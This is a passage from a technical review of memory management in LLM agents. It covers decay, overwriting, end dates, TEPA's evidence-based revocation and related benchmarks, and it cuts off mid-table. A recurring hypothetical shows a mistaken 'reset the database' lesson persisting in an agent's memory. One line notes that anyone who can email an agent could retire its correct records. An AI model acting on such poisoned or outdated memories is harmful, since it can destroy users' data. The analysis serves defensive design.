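In Lai's system a record does not even have to reach the context. Every round of conversation multiplies each weight by 0.99, and every record whose combined similarity and keyword overlap with the query exceeds 0.25 gains 0.2, up to a maximum of 1. One match makes up for about 20 rounds of neglect. If a record matches once every n rounds, its weight after each match settles at

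w = 0.2 / (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

or at 1 if this comes out higher. For n up to 22, it does. So if the tests fail once in every 22 rounds, the reset advice is back at full weight each time.

Lai tested the system in a single run with 76 invented memories and 100 queries. At the end, memories that had matched at least one query had an average weight of 0.644, and those that had matched none averaged 0.605. This 6 per cent difference changes the order only of records with almost equal similarity.

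*Selective Forgetting* renews memories even more widely. Its program starts from the nodes that best match a question, follows their links to collect up to 15 nodes, and updates the last-access date of each. It does the same when a new statement closely resembles an existing node. If an agent drew the reset lesson a second time, writing it down would therefore refresh the first copy.

Designers could renew a memory when it leads to good results, instead of whenever it is used. *When to Forget* (2026) simulated 10,000 episodes in which a memory's chance of retrieval depended on its record of success and failure. Frequently retrieved memories lost priority when they led to failures, and retrieval did not narrow to a few memories. But the simulated world never changed, and a real agent also needs to know which attempts failed. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) points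 out that the agent itself, or a similar model, usually does the grading, so it has the same weaknesses as Xiong and colleagues' coarse judge.

### What happened in experiments

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested recency on 468 facts that had changed in the real world, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The store held every version of each fact, and the correct answer was always the current one. Ranking by similarity alone put the current version first for 46 per cent of the questions and an outdated one first for 53 per cent. When recency was added to the score, the current version came first for 78 per cent.

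However, the outdated versions mostly stayed near the top, and for 94 per cent of the questions the first five records still included both a current and an outdated version. To see how much this matters, Murshed gave two language models five records at a time, taken from the results of a stronger fix than decay. This fix re-sorts the two most similar records by date, and it put the current version first for 93 per cent of the questions.

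| Records the model received | Qwen2.5 14B, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen2.5 14B, with dates | GLM-4.6, with dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by similarity | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Re-sorted by date | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |

Without dates, better ranking made the Qwen model's answers much worse. Reversing the order of the same records turned its loss of 23 percentage points into a gain of 14, so the model was apparently reacting to position. Once each record showed its year, both models could tell which version was current, and the ranking made almost no difference. Adding dates takes almost no effort, and Kerestecioglu and colleagues likewise found that dates in the prompt added about ten points. Dates help with outdated facts because the newest version is the right one, which is always true in Murshed's data. A date on the reset advice would give the model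 very little information.

*FadeMem* cut storage by 45 per cent. Its main tests were a simulated month of conversations, in which it had to keep important facts such as the user's preferences, and the LoCoMo questions that Yan and colleagues also used. The last column shows how much the answers overlapped with the correct ones on questions that combine several facts.

| System | Important facts kept | Storage used | Score on LoCoMo |
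|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain's default memory | 71.2% | 100% | 25.75 |
| MemGPT | 75.6% | 85.3% | 9.46 |
| Mem0 | 78.4% | 100% | 28.37 |
| FadeMem | 82.1% | 55.0% | 29.43 |

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from decay, because the researchers did not report a version with the decay switched off. The system also merges related records and uses two layers. Its score on LoCoMo fell to 13.63 without merging and to 19.45 with a single layer.

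*FadeMem* comes closest to testing bad memories when it adds 4,075 conflicting records to its simulated month. A language model, rather than the passage of time, had to spot each conflict. It chose the right treatment for 66 per cent of the contradictions, compared with 62 per cent for Mem0. The program then weakened the older record, with a larger cut when the two records were further apart in age. If the maximum cut leaves a record with 37 per cent of its strength and applies after 30 days, a correction that arrives a month after the error would make the full cut, but one that arrives the next day would take off only 3 per cent. The rule also assumes that the newer record is right. None of the tests included an error that nothing in the store contradicted, or advice that harms whoever follows it.

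In the architecture of Kerestecioglu and colleagues, a record can lose detail as well as weight. As it fades, it passes through six levels, from the full text through a summary and a gist to a marker that shows only that a memory once existed. This order of loss could be wrong for a mistaken record. The reset record would first lose the circumstances, such as the network trouble that afternoon, which might have made a careful reader suspicious. Its gist would still be "If the tests fail, reset the database."

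In one test, a memory system processed 120,000 events from the public issue tracker of VSCode, a code editor, and had to keep only those that later activity would refer to. Of the events it kept, 97.2 per cent were worth keeping, compared with 75.4 per cent for a store that kept everything, and its store was 58 per cent smaller. Most of the improvement came from removing duplicates.

On LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, the system at best roughly matched plain retrieval. With histories of about 50 sessions, plain retrieval answered 78.4 per cent of the questions correctly, and a version of the system that removed duplicates and faded records answered 76.8 per cent. When the system also merged related passages into summaries, accuracy fell to 48.4 per cent. With 475 sessions and room for 200,000 tokens, the system scored 70.1 per cent against 71.2 for plain retrieval,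 but with room for only 25,000 tokens it scored 38.8. No version tested the gradual loss of detail on its own, though the result for summaries is discouraging. The benchmark also could not test how the system treats bad records, because the chat histories deliberately contain no contradictions.

*FSFM* is the only one of the three systems that its designers tested on harmful content. They used 443,902 records from one Chinese province and 433,686 from all 31, taken from a customer-service assistant of China Mobile, a telephone company. To each set they added 1,000 dangerous texts, including hate speech and material about weapons, from a public collection. The system had to stay within 70 per cent of the full storage, and the baseline kept everything. Each record's score was

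0.4 × quality + 0.3 × business value + 0.2 × recency and use + 0.1 × risk

Only the third term decays. The risk term is −10 for dangerous records, −2 for those with personal data, and 0 for the rest.

The system removed all 1,000 dangerous texts, and queries took 8.6 seconds instead of 11.1. Age had little to do with the removal, because the penalty for a dangerous text applies from the first day. But under the formula above, that penalty takes only one point off a score that can reach 2.5, which would not guarantee removal. The paper also gives a version that subtracts the full ten points, which fits the result better.

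Oddly, for the single province, the system kept 99.99 per cent of the records classed as general, meaning generic or low-quality, but only 70.4 per cent of those classed as important. Deleting records at random down to the same limit would also have kept about 70 per cent of the important ones. The designers call this an intelligent trade-off. They measured what stayed in the store and how fast the system could search it, but did not test whether an agent behaved better afterwards. The reset advice would probably have been classed as important, because it is detailed, looks useful and is often used.

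### Age is not falsity

There is still a good case for decay. It takes little computation, because the program needs only a timestamp and a multiplication, whereas *FadeMem* calls a language model for every possible conflict. It is gradual, so fading a sound record slightly does little damage. If the program applies decay only when it reads a record, as *Springdrift* does, it is also reversible. Decay also suits much of what assistants store. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends fast decay for customer service, where preferences change quickly, and slow decay for legal and medical facts.

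Age is weak evidence of whether a record is any good. Kerestecioglu and colleagues tested this on 483 generated conversation turns, 377 with useful content and 106 of filler. In pairs with one turn of each kind, choosing by recency identified the useful one 51 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while choosing by length identified it 77 per cent of the time. *FSFM* similarly criticises deleting the oldest records first, because this discards valuable history and keeps recent trivia.

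Decay does the most harm when a fact is rarely mentioned but always needed. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) describes a patient with melanoma, a skin cancer, whose doctor consults the records in March 2025. A gene mutation noted in 2021 is still present and still guides the treatment. A scan result from 2023 is no longer true because the disease has progressed. With a half-life of one year, the mutation would have about a sixteenth of its original weight, and the misleading scan would have about a quarter.

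A user could protect the mutation by hand. *Memory Management and Contextual Consistency for Long-Running Low-Code Agents* (2025) describes a system that lets users give each record a value between "forget" and "retain permanently", which it adds to the record's score. But users then have to know in advance which facts will matter, and a user who trusts the reset advice could make it permanent.

Karhade instead estimates from past data how long each kind of fact usually lasts. He compared this with a single rate on an artificial collection of 118,247 medical-style facts, using 200 queries and a measure of how well the first five results were ranked, where 1 is perfect. With no decay at all the score was 0.274. A single rate for everything brought it down to 0.015. Rates fitted to each kind of fact, setting and individual brought it back to 0.260. Much of the damage was thus avoidable, but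 on this measure even carefully fitted decay did not beat leaving it out. (The fitted rates did slightly better on the share of relevant facts among the first ten results.)

The lifetimes vary widely. In the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles, category labels lasted a median of 20 years and opening sentences 43 days. In almost every group of facts, from Wikipedia and from simulated patient records, the fitted κ was below 1, which means the longer a value had stood, the less likely anyone was to replace it. The main exception was chemotherapy drugs, which doctors give in courses of fixed length.

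Designers who fit decay to curves like these get the shape that lets an old error regain its lead over a newer correction. The method also estimates how long values go unreplaced, whether or not they are true, and counts each repetition as confirmation. If the shop agent wrote down the same lesson after every reset and nobody contradicted it, that lesson would come to look as permanent as a gene mutation.

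## How can an agent retire a memory that is no longer true?

Decay depends only on a record's age and use. When a fact changes, the agent often gets better evidence, because it eventually comes across something that contradicts the old record. For example, if an email gives a new address for the shop's supplier, the program that manages the memory store can deal with the old address without waiting for it to fade. It can overwrite the address, give it an end date, or revoke it after enough evidence has built up against it.

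### Overwriting and end dates

Overwriting is the simplest method. The store has one slot for each subject, such as "supplier address", and the agent reads whatever it last wrote there. Engineers call this rule last-write-wins. The store stays small, and retrieval cannot find an outdated address because the update deleted it. However, the agent cannot recover the old address if the new one was wrong, or check it if someone later asks why a parcel went to the wrong town.

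Zep keeps the old address in its graph and gives it an end date. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, explains that Zep's engine, Graphiti, tracks when a fact was true separately from when the system recorded it. Suppose the supplier moved on 1 March and the agent found out on 10 March. The old address stops being valid on 1 March, but its record expires on 10 March. An operator can then see that the supplier was at the new address on 5 March but the store still gave the old one as current that day, which explains why the parcel went there.

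As *Time and Space* (2026) points out, an ordinary timestamp belongs to the memory and does not give the period for which the fact held. Some systems that record end dates also treat the time they learned of a change as the time it happened. *ElephantBroker* (2026) ends the old fact's validity when the new fact arrives, so its store would give the wrong location for the first nine days of March. Users also get dates wrong. *SodaMem* (2026) mentions people who say "two months ago" about something three months old, and therefore uses a matching date to raise a record's rank, not to exclude records that don't match.

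All these methods depend on the program detecting the contradiction. That is easy if the email says "our new address is", but harder if it only mentions that the old warehouse has become a gym. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists a separate benchmark, STALE, for such implicit conflicts. It also describes systems that settle conflicts at different times. MemStrata applies a fixed replacement rule to its records, while APEX-MEM keeps everything and works out the current value when asked a question. Ding and colleagues say that few studies of graph memories examine who may rewrite a relation. In the shop's case, anyone who can email the agent might be able to retire a correct address.

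### A test with rewritten facts

In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark that includes a test of how well agents update their memory. They built texts of 6,000 to 262,000 tokens from pairs of statements, one true and one rewritten to contradict it. The rewritten version always comes later, and the agent is instructed to prefer later information. Single-step questions, such as which country someone created a tool in, require one fact, while multi-step questions, such as where a person's spouse died, require several.

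*CMI-Mem* (2026) notes that the test measures how faithfully an agent uses its memory, not what it knows about the world, because the correct answers are invented. The model's training may even favor the wrong answer, since the outdated version is true in the real world.

Commercial systems did badly. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, quotes single-step scores of 18 per cent for Mem0 and 7 per cent for Zep. The scores probably come from the longest texts, because the benchmark's overview lists that length for this test. We cannot tell from them whether Zep failed to close the old facts or to find the new ones, but end dates alone clearly did not solve the problem.

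### How TEPA revokes a record

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, describe a store in which a record stays active only while recent evidence supports it. Each record has a conflict key, which identifies its subject, and a value, which is the claim or method itself. Two records conflict if they have the same key but different values. The program also keeps two counts for each record: s, the number of times evidence supported it, and f, the number of times evidence went against it. From these it estimates the chance that the record is still valid:

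q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

This is the Beta-Bernoulli estimate, a standard way to estimate a probability from successes and failures. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts, so a record with no history starts at one half, and a single outcome cannot push it to 0 or 1.

After each task, the program takes these steps:

1. It extracts a key and a value from the new evidence and finds the active records with the same key.
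2. It adds 1 to s for a record with the same value, or 1 to f for a record with a different one.
3. It revokes a record if q is below 0.3 after at least five observations. It also revokes a record if the recent success rate is below 0.34, once at least three outcomes for that key are available.
4. When a new value has three pieces of evidence in its favour, the program makes it a candidate, and activates it if its own q is at least 0.6.

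Revoked records go to an archive, and the program can reactivate one if the evidence turns round again.

Suppose the shop agent imports the supplier's price list with a converter that has worked ten times, so its q is 11/12, or 0.92. Then the supplier changes the file format and the converter stops working. After two failures q is still 11/14, or 0.79, and it would fall below 0.3 only after 25 failures in a row. The recent success rate falls much faster. If it covers the last three outcomes, two failures bring it down to 1/3, just under the limit, and the record goes to the archive. Once a different converter has worked three times, its q is 4/5, which is enough to activate it.

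### Changes the agent has to discover

Zhou and colleagues tested TEPA on tasks in which the right tool changed without warning. Each of the 50 runs used a different random seed and had 160 tasks in four phases of 40: a stable phase, a phase of light change, a full reversal in which the old tool was wrong, and a return. Simple programs, not language models, made the agents' choices, so that any difference came from the memory. A second version used real data files and software libraries.

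The table gives success rates during the full reversal. The last column has scores on the 6,000-token single-step version of MemoryAgentBench, where a language model answered 300 questions.

| Method | Simulated tools | Real files | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.298 | – |
| Append-only (keeps everything active) | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.583 |
| Last-write-wins | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.890 |
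| Clears the whole memory after a failure | 0.796 | 0.771 | 0.580 |
| Clears the whole memory at the true moment of change | 0.812 | – | – |
| TEPA without revocation | 0.211 | – | 0.630 |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.890 |

Last-write-wins did no better in the reversal than keeping everything, because in this test it writes only successful experiences. When the agent follows the old record and fails, it writes nothing, so the old record stays in memory and the agent follows it again on the next task. TEPA counts the failures against the record and can retire it before a replacement exists. On MemoryAgentBench, the text states every new fact outright, so the last write is always correct and TEPA's additional machinery provides no benefit.

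TEPA's score of 0.950 means it failed two of 40 tasks. Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to the delay before enough contrary evidence has built up. It is less clear how the agent then found the new tool so quickly. An agent that succeeds 31 per cent of the time without memory would fail about seven times, on average, before it had three successes to learn from. When the researchers cleared an agent's memory at exactly the right moment, it failed seven or eight times. TEPA presumably learned of the new tool some other way, perhaps from records of the phase of light change, so an agent facing an entirely new situation may recover more slowly.

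Outside the reversal phase, TEPA must have solved about three fewer tasks per run than append-only memory, probably because it had to switch back when the old tool worked again. The reversal made up a quarter of the 160 tasks, and TEPA's success rate there was 0.740 higher, which alone would have given it an overall lead of 0.185. Its actual overall lead was 0.167.

### When memory is worse than none

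In the reversal, an agent with append-only memory would have done better with its memory switched off. Zhou and colleagues measure this with a pollution index:

pollution index = (success without memory − success with memory) / success without memory

For append-only memory with simulated tools, the index is (0.309 − 0.210) / 0.309, or 0.32. (The paper gives 0.318, presumably from unrounded rates.) An index above zero means the memory does net harm, and an index of 1 means the agent fails every task. TEPA's index is −2.07 because its success rate was about three times that of the agent without memory.

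They also derive a condition for the index to be positive. Let p be the agent's success rate without memory, and b the amount that good records add to it. Let x be the chance that the model receives an outdated record, and y the chance that it follows the record when it does. Following the record makes the answer wrong, so

success with a sound store = p + b

success with the outdated record = p + b − xy

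The second figure is lower than p if xy is greater than b. An agent therefore does worse with memory than without it when the chance of seeing a bad record times the chance of following it is greater than the benefit of the good records.

With x = 0.6, y = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the outdated record lowers the success rate by 0.30, while the good records raise it by only 0.20. The shop agent completes 60 of 100 tasks without memory and 80 with a sound store. With the outdated record in the store, it completes 60 + 20 − 30 = 50 tasks, which gives a pollution index of 0.17.

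The calculation assumes that the agent would otherwise have completed all 30 of the lost tasks. If it would have completed only 80 per cent of them, the record accounts for only 24 lost tasks and the agent completes 56, which is still worse than having no memory.

Halving the exposure to 0.3 would bring the agent back to 65 tasks, which is above the no-memory baseline but still 15 fewer than with a sound store. Revoking a record reduces its exposure to zero. The other option is to leave the record visible and make the model less likely to follow it.

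If good records add nothing, any exposure to bad ones does net harm. Zhou and colleagues came close to this case in a test where user preferences changed and feedback in the current session already pointed to the right answer. During the reversal of preferences, the agent without memory succeeded 84 per cent of the time and the one with append-only memory 14 per cent, which gives a pollution index of 0.84. A version of TEPA that tries out each new record on three test tasks before activating it reached 87 per cent. Revocation had repaired the damage, but over the whole run this version did no better than the agent without memory.

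### Noise, keys and longer questions

The tests with changing tools and preferences were deterministic, which suits a rule that reacts to two failures in three attempts. Real tools sometimes fail temporarily. A sound method that works 80 per cent of the time has about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least twice in any three attempts, so TEPA would probably revoke it before long. A longer window would protect such methods, but Zhou and colleagues found that it slows the response to real changes.

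TEPA also needs reliable keys. In the tests, fixed rules extracted them from neatly structured data. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 5 per cent of the keys, success in the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.908. With 20 per cent corrupted, it fell to 0.777, still far better than the 0.215 for last-write-wins. Keys are harder to extract from free-form advice. A program would have to recognise that "If the tests fail, reset the database" and "Failing tests often come from a network fault" belong under the same key. Even then, whenever the tests happened to pass after a reset, that would count as support for the reset advice.

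TEPA scored poorly on long texts and on multi-step questions. On single-step questions, its score fell from 0.890 with 6,000 tokens to 0.680 with 32,000 and to zero with 262,000, where append-only memory scored 0.350. TEPA without revocation also scored zero on the longest text, so the problem is apparently how the system selects what the model reads, not revocation. On multi-step questions, TEPA scored 0.040 and append-only memory 0.080. Keeping each fact current does not ensure that the system finds the two or three facts that a question connects. These tests had only 20 to 100 questions each.

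### When a cold replaces an allergy

A key that is too broad causes a different kind of error. In Spencer's study, a memory system filed a user's permanent allergy under a general key for the user's state of health. When the user later caught a cold, the system filed the cold under the same key, and it overwrote the allergy. The replacement rule worked as designed, but it replaced a true fact that might matter for years with one that would be false within a week.

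Spencer could detect this because he set the facts before generating any text. A program generated the lives of invented users, including how long each fact would hold, and a language model turned them into chats and emails. The memory systems put 120 of 161 important facts into the expected class of permanence. With about a quarter misclassified, these classes are an unreliable basis for deciding which facts a newer one may replace.

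On ordinary updates, though, replacement worked very well. Spencer's best system correctly answered 121 of 123 questions about changed facts, including all 42 about current values and 79 of the 81 about past ones. When a fact changed, the system kept the old record but marked it as invalid, and mentioned the earlier value in the text of the new one, as in "in Leeds, previously in York". A version that kept old and new values as separate dated links in a graph correctly answered 72 of the 81 questions about the past. Spencer's explanation is that the dated links put outdated values back in front of the model.

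He also found that the harm from replacing old material to save space appears late. One system kept a fixed-length summary and dropped old material to make room for new. It correctly answered 96 per cent of the questions about the earliest events after three weeks of simulated history, but only 72 per cent after nine weeks. Its overall score fell by less than three points, so the loss was easy to miss. The graph, which had no size limit, rose from 76 to 90 per cent overall and overtook the summary system. The long test had only six users, but the change in ranking held when a second language model re-judged all the answers. Giving the model the entire history worked about as well as the best memory system, at roughly twice the reading cost.

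### Corrections that do not survive rewriting

Overwriting is even riskier when the agent keeps one block of notes and rewrites all of it at every step, because each fact has to survive every rewrite. If a fact has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each rewrite, its chance of surviving ten is about 35 per cent.

Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMBER*, studied this within single tasks of up to 30 steps on test websites. The pages are too long to keep in the context, so the agent carries only its notes from one step to the next. The researchers trained one agent to rewrite its notes at each step and another to add an entry at each step that it could not change later. Both were trained by reinforcement learning, with task success as the reward.

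In one task, the agents used a map site that accepts commands to fill in a text box but not to clear it. Both agents tried to clear a box, saw the error message and wrote it down. The overwriting agent lost the note in its next rewrite and kept trying the command, while the append-only agent did not try it again.

This pattern was common. Only 26 per cent of the overwriting agent's notes about such errors remained after two steps, and fewer than 1 per cent after five. After an invalid action was first rejected, the overwriting agent repeated it 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for the append-only agent. Both usually heeded the rejection, and much of the difference comes from cases in which the agent got stuck. The overwriting agent repeated the action six or more times in 15.4 per cent of cases, and the append-only agent in 3.3 per cent.

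The effect on task completion was modest. With a model of 9 billion parameters, the append-only agent completed 36.9 per cent of the tasks and the overwriting agent 32.8 per cent. With 27 billion parameters, the gap was only two points. Overwriting is also partly a skill that training can improve. When Savadikar and colleagues gave the smaller overwriting agent better examples of notes, checked by a model that penalised lost details, it completed 35.6 per cent. Producing those examples takes a lot of resources, whereas the append-only rule keeps every note automatically. But the append-only agent has more to read. By step 30 it was reading about 7,400 tokens per step, compared with 4,000 for the overwriting agent.

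Append-only memory did badly in Zhou and colleagues' tests but well in these tests, because almost nothing in the notes goes out of date within one task. A website that rejects a command at step 3 will still reject it at step 20. Over months, an agent needs to drop outdated methods but remember that they failed. TEPA's revocation removes the outdated method, but it also hides the record of its failures in the archive. If the old converter is the obvious choice, a model that sees no record of it may well try it again. Spencer's habit of mentioning the old value in the new record would help here, for example with "Use the new converter; the old one has failed since March."

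### What a stronger model repairs

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested whether better models make much of this unnecessary, using ten memory systems and simulated histories of 50 sessions. They distinguish four kinds of ageing. In compression ageing, the system loses details as it writes and rewrites its memory. In interference ageing, the fact is still in the store, but similar records crowd it out. In revision ageing, the agent answers with a superseded value. Maintenance ageing follows a change by the operator, such as replacing the model that writes the memory.

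The table compares GPT-4o-mini, which Xiong and colleagues also used, with the much newer GPT-6-luna. Each model answered the questions and also wrote the memory in systems that need a model to write it.

| Type of store | Facts missing by session 50 | Drop in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with a wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the model manages itself | 76% → 9% | 17 → 3 points | 50% → 6% |
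| Notes that the model regularly condenses | 88% → 97% | 16 → 17 points | 19% → 4% |
| Mem0 | 10% → 8% | 29 → 18 points | 87% → 35% |
| Full history with similarity search | 0% → 0% | 37 → 37 points | 57% → 54% |

The stronger model removed most of the ageing when it managed its own notes, but made almost no difference when it only read what a similarity search had found. No model can use a current address that the search did not retrieve. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model repairs only the stages it performs itself.

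The condensed notes show the drawback of replacement most clearly. With GPT-6-luna, the agent gave an outdated version of a changed fact only 4 per cent of the time, the best result in the table, but 97 per cent of the facts that had never changed were missing. Even the 4 per cent makes the result look better than it is, because the measure counts only answers that name another version of the fact, and so leaves out facts that were lost altogether.

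A newer model can also lose more facts when it keeps condensed notes. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 30 per cent of the facts, and the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 88 per cent. When Zhu and colleagues replaced Haiku 4.5 as the writer at session 30, the share of stored facts that survived to session 50 was 64 percentage points lower than in a run without the change. Stores that keep the full history lost nothing when the model changed. An operator should therefore back up a memory that the model rewrites before upgrading the model.

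Some questions remained difficult even when the model had the full history in its context. These were questions whose answers are not in any single record, such as what a value was before the last change or how often it has changed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the system compute these answers as each update arrives and store them.

In their main tests, they also asked the agent for each fact directly, which is easier than most real work. When they instead asked for something that depended on a remembered fact, such as an email to "my gym", accuracy fell across the systems they tested. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and the agent asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of them.

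## Can an agent keep a bad memory without acting on it?

Revocation hides a record from the model. An operator may prefer to keep the record available and intervene only when the agent is about to use it, because the record still has some use or nobody is sure yet that it is wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, consulting memory less often and filtering the results make the model less likely to receive the record, while labels and checks can make the model less likely to follow it.

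### Consulting memory only when needed

Many systems search the memory store at every turn. *Oblivion* (Rana, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that first decides whether a search is needed. The model always has a short summary of each topic in the store, the last few turns of conversation, and a small buffer of records from earlier searches. When a request arrives, the program makes two estimates of how well this material covers it. A language model judges whether the summary and the buffered records contain enough evidence, and the program calculates the average cosine similarity between the request and the buffered records. In the first round, the program searches if either estimate shows a gap, but in later rounds it searches only if both do, which prevents needless repeat searches. If the buffer is empty, the program always searches.

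Topics also fade. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, a topic's retention is

R = e^(−n/S), where S = (U + F) × T

n is the number of turns since the agent last used the topic, and T sets the overall speed of decay. U is the topic's usefulness and F its frequency of use, both between 0 and 1. With T at 10 and both U and F at 0.5, retention falls to 37 per cent after 10 unused turns and to 5 per cent after 30. Records with low retention rank lower and leave the buffer sooner, but the program never deletes them from the store.

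On LongMemEval, with GPT-4.1-mini, the system answered 90.6 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 89.0 for plain retrieval. Rana and colleagues also used GoodAI-LTM, a test that interleaves several tasks in one long conversation. When the agent had to remember things across 2,000 tokens, it solved 8.4 of 10 scenarios, compared with 6.3 for the same model reading as much of the conversation as would fit in its context window. Across 120,000 tokens, it solved only slightly more (6.7 of 11, compared with 6.4). A run at that length took a third longer but cost $9.40 instead of $35.20.

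We can learn little about bad records from these results. On the LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, the system only matched plain retrieval when using GPT-4.1-mini and scored five points lower when using GPT-4o-mini. Rana and colleagues also did not report accuracy with the gate switched off, so the gains may come from how the store is organised.

The gate also tests whether the agent has enough to go on, which is a different matter from whether what it has is true. When the tests fail, the shop agent has no explanation, so the program searches and finds the reset advice. With the advice in the buffer, the gap closes and the search stops. The system then strengthens the records that contributed to the response, which would include the advice. (Working out which ones contributed is itself difficult. As *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out, a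 record's presence in the context does not establish that the agent used it.)

A designer could instead give the model a search tool and let it decide when to look, but this seems to work badly. In small experiments reported in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), coding agents almost never consulted a memory store on their own, even when it held useful records. When the surrounding program inserted the same records at set cues, the agents received them every time.

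### Filtering what comes back

Once a search starts, the program can exclude records before the model reads them. Typically it narrows the store by age, task or type of memory, then ranks the rest by similarity. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) warns that a loose filter lets in noise and a strict one can exclude history the agent needs.

*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, has an especially strict filter. It gives a record a score of minus infinity if the record belongs to another code repository, has passed its end date, has an active successor, or meets certain other conditions. High similarity can outweigh a lowered retrieval weight, but it can't outweigh this score. It is unknown whether the filter helps, because the researchers never ran their planned comparison with retrieval by similarity alone, and the measured rate of harmful memories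 was zero in every version they did run.

The reset advice would probably pass such a filter anyway, because the filter can only act on doubts that someone has already recorded. The advice belongs to the right repository, has no end date or successor, and comes from a real episode.

### Old and new side by side

If the filter lets through both an old fact and its replacement, the model has to choose between them. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested how well two open models do this, using the rewritten facts from MemoryAgentBench. They took 74 questions for which the benchmark has an older and a newer statement, and gave the model four numbered statements at a time. In one condition, these were the newer statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, they replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated one. In the prompt, they told the model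 that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced lower-numbered ones, and that it should go by the statements even where they contradicted general knowledge.

Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, answered all 74 questions correctly in the first condition and 33 in the second. Qwen3, with 14 billion, answered all 74 correctly in the first and 65 (87.8 per cent) in the second. In all 50 cases where the swap turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model gave the outdated value.

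Both models could evidently read and repeat the newer fact. They also had an explicit rule for choosing between the old and new facts, but the smaller model still broke it more often than not. An instruction to prefer the latest version is therefore a poor substitute for removing the old one from the context. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that revocation helped on the same benchmark.

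It is less certain how far this applies to ordinary agents, because the outdated statements were mostly true in the real world. For example, the model had to answer that the capital of France was Harare when the prompt also contained "Paris". Without any statements, Qwen2.5 got none of the 74 questions right, so its training favoured the old values. The effect could be much weaker for a supplier's address, which the model did not learn in training, but just as strong for an old version of a popular programming library. Murshed's models, which chose between dated versions of real facts, did better. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest using unfamiliar names, or reversing the order, to separate the effect of age from that of prior knowledge.

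In a separate test with Qwen2.5, raising the limit on retrieved statements from 64 to 512 tokens lowered accuracy on the same 74 questions from 26 to 12 per cent. Both versions were already in the context at the 64-token limit.

### Noticing that a memory has expired

The models could at least tell from the numbers which statement was newer and that the two conflicted. In ordinary conversation, people rarely announce that they are replacing a fact. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark invalidates an earlier one without mentioning it. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and later asks how to recover from a broken leg.

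Each scenario had three tests. The first was a direct question about whether the old fact still held ("does the user still commute by cycling?"). The second was a request that took the old fact for granted, such as one for a bicycle maintenance plan. The third was a task that depended on the new situation, such as planning the week's commute. The table shows the share of acceptable replies. The last three systems all used GPT-4o-mini.

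| System | Asked directly | Question assumes the old fact | Task depends on the new fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shortened history | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| LightMem, a memory system | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem, the researchers' own system | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

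Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was the best of the plain models. It usually recognised an expired fact when asked about it, but mostly went along with a user who assumed the fact was still true. This is a problem for anyone hoping to leave old records in place, because people's requests often contain such assumptions.

Poor retrieval explains only part of this. LightMem found the new evidence for 77.5 per cent of the questions that assumed the old fact, but still failed on 99 per cent of the questions where it had found that evidence. Chao and colleagues traced the problem to the step where the system writes to memory. When new evidence arrived, the system retrieved the old record in 60.5 per cent of cases but judged that only 3.3 per cent of those records needed an update.

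When new evidence arrives, their own system marks each affected record as current, stale, replaced or unresolved. It also searches related topics, so news of a broken leg leads it to check records about the commute. Stale records stay in the store as history, but the model is not allowed to treat them as current. The system raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7 to 68 per cent, although the model was still well behind Gemini on tasks that depended on the new fact.

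*MoM* (2026) reports a similar advantage for resolving a conflict once and recording the result. In its test, an agent received two conflicting reports of where an object was, and later the result of a check that settled the question. When the memory store recorded the resolution, the agent answered 97.9 per cent of later questions correctly. With only the raw reports, the model detected the conflict 96.4 per cent of the time, but it had to resolve it again for every question and was right in 57.1 per cent of cases.

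Until such a check is made, it may be best to show the model both versions and hold off acting. In the *StateFuse* (2026) tests, agents always succeeded when they could see a conflict and had to verify before acting on it. When the store kept only the latest entry, they acted confidently on a wrong value 40 per cent of the time.

### When experience is worse than none

A tool can change without producing any new evidence. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a calendar, a task list and a mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. An agent completed a task itself, such as scheduling a meeting, and then received another task of the same kind. Between the two tasks, the service changed without notice for some agents and stayed the same for others. A comparison group of novices received only the later task. The six models were Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B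 and the "Flash" versions of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8.

In one case, the name of the calendar's participant field changed from "attendees" to "guests". If the agent used the old name, the service returned the same response as for a correct call, but ignored the field and stored a meeting with no participants. The agent could always discover the error by reading the stored meeting.

| What changed | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
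|---|---|---|---|
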